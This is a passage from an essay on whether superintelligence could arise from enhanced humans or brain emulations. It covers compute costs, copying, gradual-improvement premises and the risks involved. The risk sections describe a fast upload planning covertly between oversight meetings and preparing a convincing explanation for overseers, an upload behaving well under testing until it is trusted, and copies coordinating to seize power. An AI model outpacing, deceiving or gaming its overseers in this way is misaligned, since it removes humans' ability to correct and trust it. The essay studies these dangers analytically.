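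Engineers could approach the lower figure through distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a replacement for each region on its recorded activity. Training on the emulation's behaviour alone would take far longer. djbinder thinks distillation might capture a person's next few seconds of responses with fairly little compute, but doubts that it would capture how their beliefs and memories change over months. A network trained only on behaviour would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

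The detail required also depends on how long the emulation has to run. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but learning is more easily disrupted. djbinder points out that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects people's cognitive style. A less detailed model might therefore be good enough for a conversation but not for the long study that could make the emulation superintelligent.

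In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a typical emulation as running about a thousand times faster than a person. He reasons that brains do most of their work in parallel, so owners could buy more speed by adding hardware, at a roughly proportional cost. On djbinder's figures, simulating the neurons alone at that speed would take about 2.3 million H100s. Each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. This wouldn't violate the laws of physics, but the machine would have to fit in a large room and have much faster connections than any data centre's network.

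Engineers have started to build more suitable hardware. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it and work only when signals arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 1,300 to hold 170 trillion synapses. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to these chips, because the simulated voltages change continuously even when no signal arrives.

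The cost estimates therefore differ mainly in how much biological detail they assume an emulation needs. The gap between 5 and 1,000 times human speed depends more on hardware, because even very simple simulated neurons could not run at Hanson's speeds on today's networks.

### Speed, copies and saved states

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways a mind on a computer could outdo a biological one. Copying and faster hardware require no theory of how the brain thinks. Most of the other advantages depend on how easily people can understand and modify minds.

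| Upgrade | What engineers must understand first | Speed definition | Origin definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| More speed | Nothing new about the brain | Weak, if thousands of times faster | Weak only if speed is enough to beat the best people in nearly every field |
| Copies | Nothing new | Each copy is an ordinary mind | Each copy is an ordinary mind |
| Saved states | Nothing new | No change | No change |
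| More neurons or new modules | How circuits grow, connect and learn | Strong, if better in kind | Weak while the design stays human |
| Edited motivation | Which circuits produce drives, and what else they do | No change by itself | No change by itself |
| Merged minds | How each brain represents what it knows | Strong, if better in kind | Weak while the design stays human |

Sotala notes that a mind just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. Fast emulations could also design faster computers, move onto them and design the next ones sooner. The time needed to build the machines would eventually limit this cycle, and the links between chips probably would too. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years processing power has tripled, while the capacity of these links has grown only 1.4-fold.

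Much greater speed could eventually produce a weak superintelligence under the origin definition too. If mastering 200 fields takes a gifted person 2,000 years, an upload running five times faster would need 400 years. One running a thousand times faster would need two years, assuming its memory could hold everything it learned and it didn't run out of new ideas.

Copying is also simple in principle. Operators would pause the emulation, copy its stored state to a second set of chips and start both. The copy would be ready at once with all of the original's skills, whereas most people take two or three decades to become productive. Sotala puts the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. At $40,000 an hour, that would pay for only about six hours of running the copy.

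High running costs undermine some older forecasts about copying. Hanson expects employers to copy whichever worker accepts the lowest wage, until wages fall to the price of the hardware, but at djbinder's prices nobody would copy an ordinary worker. Sotala estimates that a digital mind might take over enough computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, but assumes each copy would need only 10^13 operations a second. Those computers combined would provide less than half the computing power that one emulation needs under djbinder's most optimistic estimate.

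Copies of one person would share that person's blind spots. A hundred copies of a physicist could check a hundred calculations at once, but if the physicist had misunderstood a theory, every copy would start with the same misunderstanding.

Saved states would let operators use an emulated mind only at its best. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation regularly and finding the state in which it works most productively, perhaps when it is rested and interested. For each short task, the operators would start a copy from that state and delete it afterwards. For a longer job, they would let the emulation learn what it needs, save it again, and use the new state for each part of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

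Besides raising ethical questions about deleting so many minds, the method loses each deleted copy's experience. An upload that always restarts from the same morning would never build on yesterday's idea unless someone wrote it down. The method therefore suits answering questions and checking proofs much better than developing a new theory over ten years. It gives the owner more hours of a person's best thinking, but no thinking beyond what that person could have done.

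### Adding to the brain

Making the upload think better requires changing the brain model itself. Sotala suggests extra computing power might act as a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. Brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, which gives this some support. But the human correlation is fairly weak, so adding more of the same tissue may not achieve much.

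Storing additional neurons and synapses would be fairly easy, since doubling the number of synapses would roughly double the number of chips. Connecting the new neurons usefully would be much harder. Engineers could add neurons with weak connections and let the emulation's own learning strengthen the useful ones, but they would need accurate update rules for the slowest changes, in which brains form and remove synapses over days and weeks. Without those rules, an emulation might run well for an hour but be unable to make use of added neurons.

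Trial and error could replace some of the missing understanding. Shulman proposes altering an emulation to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, testing the results, and starting the next round from the best version. The same approach could test different ways of teaching. Unlike a patient, an upload has a backup, so a failed experiment doesn't destroy the original. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but occasionally to improve it.

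At djbinder's prices, a search that tested 1,000 altered copies for one subjective month each, at five times human speed, would cost about $6 billion. It would take about ten months with 1% of the world's AI chips, which could run 20 emulations at a time. A month is also too short to reveal damage that develops slowly. The search would be far more practical if emulations needed much less detail, and therefore less compute.

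The most ambitious additions are new mental modules, parts of the mind that specialise in one kind of information. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would process code the way the visual cortex processes images. People see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, because the visual system picks out what stays the same. Someone with a codic cortex would similarly see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. A module for designing modules would be especially valuable, because each improvement to it would make the next one easier.

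To build such a module, engineers would have to know which features it should detect and how to pass them to the rest of the brain. Sotala cites a production-planning program that became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, 1,000 times from hardware and 43,000 times from better algorithms. Programmers could improve the algorithms because they understood the program. Nobody designed or documented the brain's wiring, so we can infer little from software's progress about how quickly uploads could improve. djbinder adds that making someone much smarter is a far larger change than the small biochemical ones that already alter personality, and expects such a change to be harder to interpret than changes to an AI.

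### Motivation and merging

An upload that never got bored would have an advantage over people. Saved states can achieve something similar for short tasks, but Sotala also considers editing the brain to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue directly. Engineers would have to find the circuits involved and learn what else they do. Boredom, for example, helps people abandon hopeless approaches, so an upload without it might persist with them.

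It would also be hard to check the result by asking the upload. Sotala describes an upload that eases its distress about dead friends by giving itself the delusion that they are alive. Afterwards it might see nothing to fix. Testing altered copies before adopting a change would be safer. It might be possible to prove mathematically that a change leaves a carefully designed AI's goals intact, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove this for an emulated brain with 170 trillion synapses.

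Merging two uploads is probably the hardest upgrade. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so joining uploads of different people would require translating between them. Recent copies of one person would be easier to merge because they start with identical wiring, but their later changes could still conflict. Suppose a connection had a strength of 1.0 when the copies separated, then rose to 1.2 in one copy as it learned Japanese and fell to 0.9 in the other as it learned chemistry. A merged mind could use the average of 1.05 or add both changes to get 1.1, but either value might spoil both skills, because each copy learned with its own value in place. Engineers would have to understand what the connection does in each skill before they could choose a value.

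Sotala also discusses transferring single skills. If skills were separate enough, one upload could learn chemistry and pass it to all the others, so each mind would have much less need to spend centuries studying. But in a human brain, knowing chemistry also involves language, memory and spatial reasoning, so the part to copy may have no clear boundary.

Some minds might instead exchange thoughts directly while keeping their memories separate. With a narrow link, they would be a well-coordinated team of human intellects. With a wide enough link, they might become a single mind that could consider far more at once than any person can. That mind would be strong under the speed definition. It might still be weak under the origin definition, but that is debatable, because every part would have a human design but no human brain is made of several others.

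## The argument for a gradual path, premise by premise

None of these technologies looks able to turn an ordinary person into a superintelligence in one step, but on a gradual path, each improvement would only have to produce people or uploads who could make the next one.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

"Gradual" can mean small steps in ability, slow change over time, or the piecemeal replacement of one person's brain. A path can be gradual in one of these ways and abrupt in another.

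| Change | Ability | Time | The person's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten laboratory rounds of embryo selection | One jump, of less than 130 IQ points on Bostrom's optimistic figures, or at most about 50 with a score that explains 10% of the variation | About 25 years, including childhood | No change, because the result is a new person |
| Destroying a brain to scan it, then running the upload | No change | Sudden | Replaced all at once |
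| Replacing a brain neuron by neuron | No change | Hours to years | Replaced piece by piece |
| Many small upgrades to an upload | Small steps | Possibly weeks | Altered piece by piece |

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes how the neuron-by-neuron method might work. Tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches to a neuron, learns how it responds to signals, installs a substitute and moves on to another. To replace all 86 billion neurons in ten years, the robots would have to replace about 270 a second. If every substitute did exactly what the original had done, the person would behave as before throughout and might not notice anything.

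Chalmers uses this case to argue that an upload would be conscious. If consciousness disappeared suddenly along the way, it must have depended on a single neuron, or on something even smaller if the robots replaced that neuron in parts. If it faded, people partway through would have lost much of their experience but would sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe. He is less sure that the upload would be the same person, and would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed to make one.

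But a perfect substitute would leave the person's abilities unchanged. To make the person more intelligent, the robots would have to install something better than the original neurons, and then the person might not behave as before.

### From ultraintelligent machines to ultraintelligent people

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that minds could keep improving on one another in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

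In the discussion of *SRG 4*, a participant rewrote Good's argument to apply to an "ultraintelligent person". Improving people is also an intellectual activity, so someone who far surpassed everyone else at it could "produce even better people". Another participant thought this worked as well as the original. In practice, though, a machine could start building its successor as soon as the design was ready, whereas a person who discovers how to have cleverer children must wait for them to grow up, and the children may choose other work.

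The gradual path needs five premises:

1. Human intelligence depends on causes that people can alter.
2. Some method of altering them keeps working beyond the present human range.
3. Every step leaves a working mind.
4. As minds become abler, the next step is no harder for them than the last one was.
5. Nothing stops the process before it reaches superintelligence.

If all five premises are true, small steps will eventually produce a superintelligence from human minds. Steps that always took the same time would also produce one, so the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

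### Altering the causes of intelligence

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that thought depends partly on a nonphysical mind that no technology can reach. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but sees little evidence that anything nonphysical controls behaviour in a way that nobody could reproduce. The premise also requires only that part of intelligence depends on the brain, and brain injuries show that much of it does.

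A better objection is that people have mostly raised intelligence by removing causes of harm. *SRG 4* reports that IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the rise may be ending. One participant suspects that the main cause changed over time, from better nutrition early on to smaller families in mid-century and then lower exposure to lead. The participant roughly calculates that the fall in lead exposure may have added 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, but very little since, because exposure was already low.

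The first premise is probably the safest of the five. Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so there must be changes that raise a brain's ability as well as changes that repair it. Removing lead is a repair, and it cannot take anyone beyond what a healthy brain can do.

### Methods that keep working

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation on its own isn't obviously extendible either, because once an upload behaves like the original, a more accurate copy will be no more intelligent. Software is different, because programmers can nearly always find something to improve in a program, and can give a learning program a better algorithm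 or more training.

All the human routes therefore seem likely to reach a limit. Embryo selection, for example, can't continue once the chosen embryos have all the favourable variants that geneticists know of. One reply is that a new method can take over when an old one reaches its limit, as lower lead exposure may have done when better nutrition could add little more. Chalmers argues similarly that emulation could lead to an extendible method. Large numbers of fast uploads could speed up research, and studying emulated brains could reveal how thinking works.

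This reply makes superintelligence more likely, but not necessarily superintelligence of human origin, because the method that takes over might be ordinary AI. Chalmers suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological brain is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", since biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. Altering uploads is the most promising extendible method that would keep a human design, but it would depend on accurate update rules, which nobody has.

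Vinge was more hopeful about starting from humans. He thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. In his view, building on ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then making machines that replicate all of it.

Humans' large head start doesn't make further progress easy. Someone who inherits a working factory without any plans can run it at once and still have no idea how to double its output. Vinge's comparison also assumes that AI developers must first understand human minds. They have trained very capable systems without doing so, and they can modify and test those systems much more freely than anyone can modify a brain.

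### Steps that leave a working mind

Bostrom and Sandberg warn that when people alter complex evolved systems they understand poorly, the changes "often fail or backfire". This is a problem for any long series of upgrades. Some damage will also go unnoticed, and later upgrades will build on it.

Even with perfect testing, small steps might lead to a dead end. We can picture possible brains as points on a landscape, where the height of each point is that brain's intelligence. Someone who only ever steps uphill may get stuck on top of a low hill, even though there are much higher hills nearby. Human brains might already be at the top of such a hill.

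Chalmers thinks getting stuck is unlikely because a brain can vary in so many ways, and it is stuck only if every possible small change fails. If each change independently has a 1% chance of helping, the chance that none of 100 changes helps is 37%, but the chance that none of 1,000 helps is only 0.004%. This is a strong reply if many changes are independent. But at those odds, about 99 out of 100 experiments would fail. The owners of an upload could restore a backup after each failure, while a failed experiment on an embryo could leave a child with a lifelong disability.

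Chalmers adds that designers need not improve minds step by step. If they can identify a better kind of mind that is quite different from existing ones, they can move straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". That may well be possible, but it keeps the argument's conclusion by abandoning small steps. It would also require a much better theory of the brain than trial and error does, because designers could not learn from a slightly less altered mind first.

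### Whether the next step gets harder

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom analyses further improvement with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a mind more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the mind is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group, summarises Bostrom's view of how recalcitrance would change for each method.

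| Method | How recalcitrance changes |
|---|---|
| Diet and public health | Rises steeply, because the largest gains come first |
| Drugs | Rises, though a few easy gains may remain |
| Genetic enhancement | Falls as the technology improves, then rises |
| Emulation | Probably falls after the first human upload, and eventually rises |

Bostrom expects progress to become easier after the first upload. Until then, it requires expensive scanning and image analysis. Afterwards, programmers could experiment on software and organise uploads in new ways.

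The equation is true by definition, so the pace of progress depends on how its two parts change. Suppose that the enhanced minds do all the research and that their effort grows in proportion to their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, each doubling of intelligence takes the same time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and if it quadruples, four times as long. Progress continues in all three cases, but in the last one, if the first doubling took 10 years, the fifth would take 2,560.

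Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, and infinitely many such steps would raise intelligence by only about 21%. Research often becomes harder in this way. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel prize, involved little more than putting a flake on a surface and attaching a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking several nearly perfect layers and then destroying the surface underneath them.

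Chalmers still thinks that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to a further gain of more than 10%. He notes that a modest difference in ability between people can make an enormous difference to what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that ability matters for discovery. It is weaker evidence about enhancement, because Turing did not design a more intelligent person, and nobody has yet produced a person whose intelligence exceeds the human range.

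Who does the research also matters. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a system far from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save only 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement would arrive very slightly sooner.

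Enhanced people would start in a similar position. Suppose that 10,000 ordinary researchers work on enhancement, and 100 enhanced people join them, each as productive as five ordinary researchers. The field's output rises by 5%, so a step that would have taken 10 years takes about nine and a half. To halve the time, the field would need 2,000 enhanced researchers, and even that assumes that having more people think about the work is enough to speed it up.

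### A toy model of the steps

Suppose that the first step takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the steps together then take

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20 years

The tenth step would take a week, and in theory infinitely many steps would fit into the 20 years. Chalmers quotes an early version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who assumed in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' subjective time. Once AIs do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time until the next, so the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Physical limits would end any such series early, and Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

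The total time depends heavily on how long each step takes relative to the one before. If each step takes 90% as long as the last, the total is 100 years instead of 20, and if all the steps take equally long, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky chose one half because his researchers ran twice as fast after every step, but a genetically enhanced researcher would not run any faster.

Many improvements also take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. If each step requires a child to grow up, it must take at least about 20 years, which rules out a runaway however able the parents are. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* suggests even longer steps, estimating that a person needs 16 years to develop full fluid intelligence and another 20 to become a chief hardware designer. The participant adds that Steve Wozniak did so by 24, but when computers were much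 simpler.

For uploads, the minimum is the time testing takes. The last two rows of the table assume an upload running at five times human speed.

| What each step requires | Shortest step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| A child grows up | 20 years | 200 years |
| A child grows up and becomes a leading specialist | 36 years | 360 years |
| Testers watch an upgraded upload for ten subjective years | 2 years | 20 years |
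| Testers watch an upgraded upload for one subjective month | 6 days | 2 months |

More than ten steps might be necessary. Chalmers suggests, purely as an example, that superintelligence might mean a hundred times human intelligence, on some measure for which that makes sense. If each step increased intelligence by 10%, reaching that level would take 49 steps. These would take nearly a thousand years with children, about a century with careful testing of uploads, and about ten months with hasty testing. Anyone in a hurry would therefore have a strong incentive to test too little.

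Ten rounds of embryo selection in the laboratory might take only five years, but the field would gain nothing from them until a resulting child had grown up, some 20 years later. In the model, all ten rounds therefore count as a single step of about 25 years. That step would also be large, and there would be no people born from the earlier rounds in whom anyone could check that those rounds had been safe.

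Bostrom calls a transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks a moderate or fast transition is more likely. By the same standard, any path that depends on children would be slow, while upgrading uploaded minds could be moderate.

### What could stop the process

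Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want to continue, or others might stop them. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, although he is far from certain that there would be any defeaters.

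People could lose interest in enhancement or refuse it at many points. Every genetic step needs parents willing to use a new procedure on their child and regulators who allow it. Enhanced people might also decide that creating even more capable successors was not in their interest. Chalmers notes that one superhuman AI determined to create greater ones might overcome such reluctance if it came first, but other AIs at its level might be able to restrain it. The same would apply to enhanced people.

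Competition might make a ban hard to maintain. Vinge argued that advances in automation are so advantageous that banning them only ensures someone else gets them first. When Chalmers discussed AI at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the government would not stop superhuman AI, for much the same reason. The argument is less convincing for genetic enhancement, because a country that allowed it would gain only a small advantage after about 20 years, which few governments would consider urgent. Most countries that restrict heritable editing have kept their restrictions. After gene-edited babies were born in China in 2018, the scientist responsible was imprisoned, and no race followed. Faster uploads would give their owners an advantage almost at once, so a ban on them would probably be harder to maintain.

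A slow path also leaves more time for something to stop the work. If there were a 2% chance each year that something would permanently end it, a 20-year programme would have a 67% chance of finishing, but a 200-year programme would have less than 2%. Over centuries, people could also develop AI first, which would make the effort unnecessary.

### From enhanced brains to emulation

The longest gradual path would start with enhanced human brains and continue with uploads. Bostrom treats both technologies as incremental. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he thinks scanning brains, turning the scans into models and building powerful enough computers could all come from steady progress.

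A participant in that discussion argued that the result could still arrive abruptly. Engineers who design a technology from scratch usually get early versions that work a little, but with emulation they would be "stealing" a finished technology from evolution. The participant compared this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps in a locked room nearby. Our lock-picking tools might improve a little every year without giving us any nanotechnology, until one more small improvement opened the door.

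Uploads could become economically valuable suddenly, because a model with only half of a person's synapses in the right place may be of no use as a colleague. But researchers would almost certainly emulate a mouse first, and people would notice that warning. The pace also depends on which technology is ready last. If it is computing, the first human uploads will probably be slow and expensive. If it is knowledge of how neurons change as they learn, there may already be enough chips to run many uploads as soon as someone makes that discovery.

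A faithful upload is exactly as able as the original, so uploading does not itself increase ability. But an upload can be backed up, copied and run at a higher speed, so the minimum time for each later step could fall from 20 years to days or weeks. Runaway progress, previously ruled out by the slow pace, might then become possible.

Genetic enhancement would also not bring anyone's mind closer to being software. It could help emulation only by producing more capable neuroscientists, and ordinary neuroscientists might finish the work before the enhanced children grew up. The two halves of the path are therefore largely separate, and emulation would not have to wait for enhancement.

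### From weak to strong

If Bostrom is right that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, weak superintelligence on the speed definition would lead to strong superintelligence. A sped-up upload would have a great deal of time to try to build a better kind of mind. Whether it succeeded would depend on whether understanding minds mainly takes time or itself requires a better kind of mind.

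On the origin definition, the path leads to strong superintelligence only if later minds no longer use the human design. Chalmers expects this to happen eventually, either because people replace so much of the brain that its biological core disappears or because they design wholly new systems. Vinge mentions a possible precedent. The chemist Cairns-Smith speculated that biological life began as an accessory to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If he was right, biological life eventually stopped depending on the crystals.

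The change might come before anyone had reached weak superintelligence. At every stage, the ablest people and uploads could work either on improving minds like their own or on building AI, and the five premises do not determine which they would choose. An upload who wanted a superintelligence soon might reasonably decide that writing a new mind would be easier than rebuilding an undocumented human one with 170 trillion synapses.

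## The risks, and whether a human starting point makes them smaller

Writing a new mind might be easier than improving an uploaded one, but many people think it would be more dangerous. They expect a mind that began as a person to keep caring about people.

### The argument from human values

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans already have human values.
2. Enhancement and uploading preserve those values.
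3. An enhanced human or an upload would therefore be safer than a machine built from nothing.

Starting from human minds appeals mainly to people who think that good values are hard to build. Sotala sees a strong possibility that only a very narrow range of goals would lead to results most people would welcome. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compares designing a safe and powerful AI to threading a needle. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity". A text about a 2023 workshop, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, describes emulation as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

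The conclusion follows only if a mind with human values can also be safely trusted with superhuman power. "Human values" must mean the motives people actually have, which include spite and ambition. Salamon acknowledged this with a picture of marching soldiers.

Suppose 1 in 100 people would abuse great power. If doctors enhanced 1,000 randomly chosen people, about ten would be dangerous, but the other 990 would be roughly as able and could restrain them. If a laboratory uploaded one person who then became far more capable than everyone else, there would be a 1% chance of a disaster that nobody could stop. The chance might be higher in practice, since people who badly want power would be keen to volunteer.

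In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests reducing the risks by using existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate, and by designing institutions in advance that give emulations good reasons to cooperate. We couldn't prepare this well for an unfamiliar kind of machine. But psychologists have studied people who live among equals and can't copy themselves, so their findings may not apply to emulations.

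Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be clearly safer than building AI, but he was disappointed. He expected it to create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have made us treat competition as deadly. He raised the possibility that a mind built from scratch would be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". But evolution also gave us affection and guilt, which a new machine would lack unless its designers found a way to supply them.

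The comparison has also changed since Vinge wrote, because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder calls the safety case for emulation weak, partly because these models already represent human values in detail and engineers can inspect them more easily than a brain. But a model could know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does. A faithful upload of a kind person would do both, so the human route still has an advantage if the upload is faithful and stays kind.

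### Whether enhancement preserves values

Small chemical changes can alter a personality. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be permanently in a similar state. djbinder thinks it quite possible that an upload would be effectively drunk or insane. Bostrom, writing for The Conversation in 2014, expected engineers to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before they could copy anyone's beliefs and personality faithfully. Such a mind might still be good at mathematics, and its owners would then be tempted to use it.

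Deliberate upgrades add to the risk. Salamon warns that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. If engineers try many alterations and keep whichever copy scores highest on tests of reasoning, nothing protects the traits the tests don't measure. In Chalmers's example, superintelligence might take 49 steps of 10% each. Suppose each step also shifted the upload's compassion by 0.2 SD. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 1.4 SD, but shifts in the same direction would add up to 9.8 SD. A tester who compared each version only with the previous one would see a change of 0.2 SD and might approve every step. Comparing each version with the saved original would be much safer, if the testers knew which traits to check.

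*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives emulation a much higher potential for value drift than the other routes. A genetically enhanced child would still have a human body, human hormones and a childhood among other people, all of which help form a person's values.

Values may also drift through experience alone. An upload running at five times human speed would live through a century in 20 years, and one running at a thousand times human speed would do so in about five weeks. Nobody knows what several centuries of experience would do to a person. Vinge asks what "fellow-feeling" a vastly expanded mind could have with its original self. A mind that had little might have even less with other people.

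*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can observe and guide their own minds, which gives them more control over how their values drift than a laboratory has over drift in an AI's values. On this view, greater intelligence should improve self-understanding and make values more stable. That may be true for some people, but intelligence also helps people justify what they already want, and someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values. Drift can also be good, since a slave owner from 1700 whose values never changed would still defend slavery.

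Testing is a more practical defence. Shulman proposes putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, while examining the software directly to check their loyalties. The operators would run only copies of a state that had passed, and delete each copy before its experiences could change it. Deletion would prevent drift, but it would also rule out the years of learning that an upload would need to master every field. An upload that suspected a test might also behave well until its owners trusted it. *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) considers whether emulations that fail these tests could still help to produce better ones.

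Moving slowly is another safeguard, because people could see how one generation of enhanced children turned out before altering the next. Owners of uploads, however, would be tempted to hurry. The argument from human values is therefore most convincing for modest genetic enhancement, which would not produce a superintelligence, and least convincing for a heavily edited upload, which might.

### What each danger depends on

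Some dangers would arise only if minds ran fast or were copied. Others could come from any large increase in ability, or from research that never produced a superintelligence.

| Danger | What it depends on | Routes affected |
|---|---|---|
| A mind outpaces its overseers | Speed | Emulation |
| Copies act as a single group | Copying | Emulation |
| A small elite or a state seizes power | Any rise in ability that others lack; speed and copying make it worse | All |
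| People invent more dangerous technology | Any rise in ability | All |
| Brain research helps developers build poorly understood AI | The research itself | Emulation |
| Developers mistreat uploads | Editing, copying and deletion | Emulation |
| Edits harm children | The attempt, even if ability does not rise | Genetic editing |

### Outpacing human oversight

If a committee reviews an upload's work once a week and the upload runs at five times human speed, it has five weeks of thinking time between meetings. At a thousand times human speed, it has about 19 years, long enough to form a plan, carry out the parts that need only a computer, and prepare a convincing explanation for the committee.

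The owners could pause the upload between meetings or run it more slowly. Vinge doubted that such restraint would last. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a mind clearly less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. His argument seems right for rival companies, but less so for a single project with a long lead.

djbinder estimates that current hardware would allow only about five times human speed, which makes the danger smaller than Vinge imagined. Salamon suggests that fast uploads could also help people monitor later, less humanlike AI, and imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead. In those four years, uploads running a thousand times faster than people would have 4,000 years of thinking time for safety research. At five times human speed they would have 20 years, which is still useful. But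 the same uploads could spend the time designing weapons, so the benefit depends on who controls them.

### Copies that act as one group

Shulman argues that emulations would tend to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some people might accept deletion because they think survival requires only a mind continuous with their own, so losing a copy made last night would be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might accept deletion because they put a cause above their own lives, as soldiers do.

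Competition would then favour these groups. If emulations multiplied until their wages barely covered the cost of their hardware, a group that deleted tired copies and replaced them with rested ones could outbid emulations that refused to be deleted. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would see the loss as routine because it could replace the dead copies once it had rebuilt the hardware.

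The greatest danger is political. A ruler could fill the army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and regularly replace them with fresh copies so that their loyalty never faded. There might be as many of these copies as there are other residents. A government could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

Shulman also suggests that copied minds could help countries that distrust each other enforce treaties. Two countries could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies loyal to each side, to check that neither was breaking a treaty. If the inspectors returned to a saved state after each visit, they could not take military secrets home. Enforceable treaties might prevent a race to adopt mental alterations that raise productivity but risk insanity or a change of values. But the same ability to coordinate would make it easier for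 one group to rule the world, which would be a disaster if its values were bad.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values requires sacrifices, especially on a large scale. Firms achieve more of it than nations do. Copies with different jobs would be hard to merge, so an organisation that allowed only short-lived copies of one central mind would lose much of what they learned. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits with fewer sacrifices. He accepts that copies trained for the same work would cooperate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

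The cost of hardware supports Hanson for now. At djbinder's prices, a police force of a million copies would cost $40 billion an hour. But a dictator might need only a few hundred incorruptible copies in the most important posts to make a coup much harder. Copying could also undermine elections without any self-sacrifice. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Anders Sandberg, a leading emulation researcher, worries that someone could stuff a ballot box with copies of themselves.

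### Who controls the technology

Even without copying, an elite could arise if only a few people could afford enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the blogger TsviBT, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), writes that societies usually rely on a majority to restrain the few who would do serious harm. If only a minority has a powerful technology, dangerous people might capture it, or its owners might become dangerous. If the technology is widely available, the majority also becomes better at restraining wrongdoers.

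This is a good argument for making embryo selection cheap, but it applies less well to emulation. An upload would need so many chips that the first owners would probably be governments or very large companies, which could keep the best upgrades for themselves.

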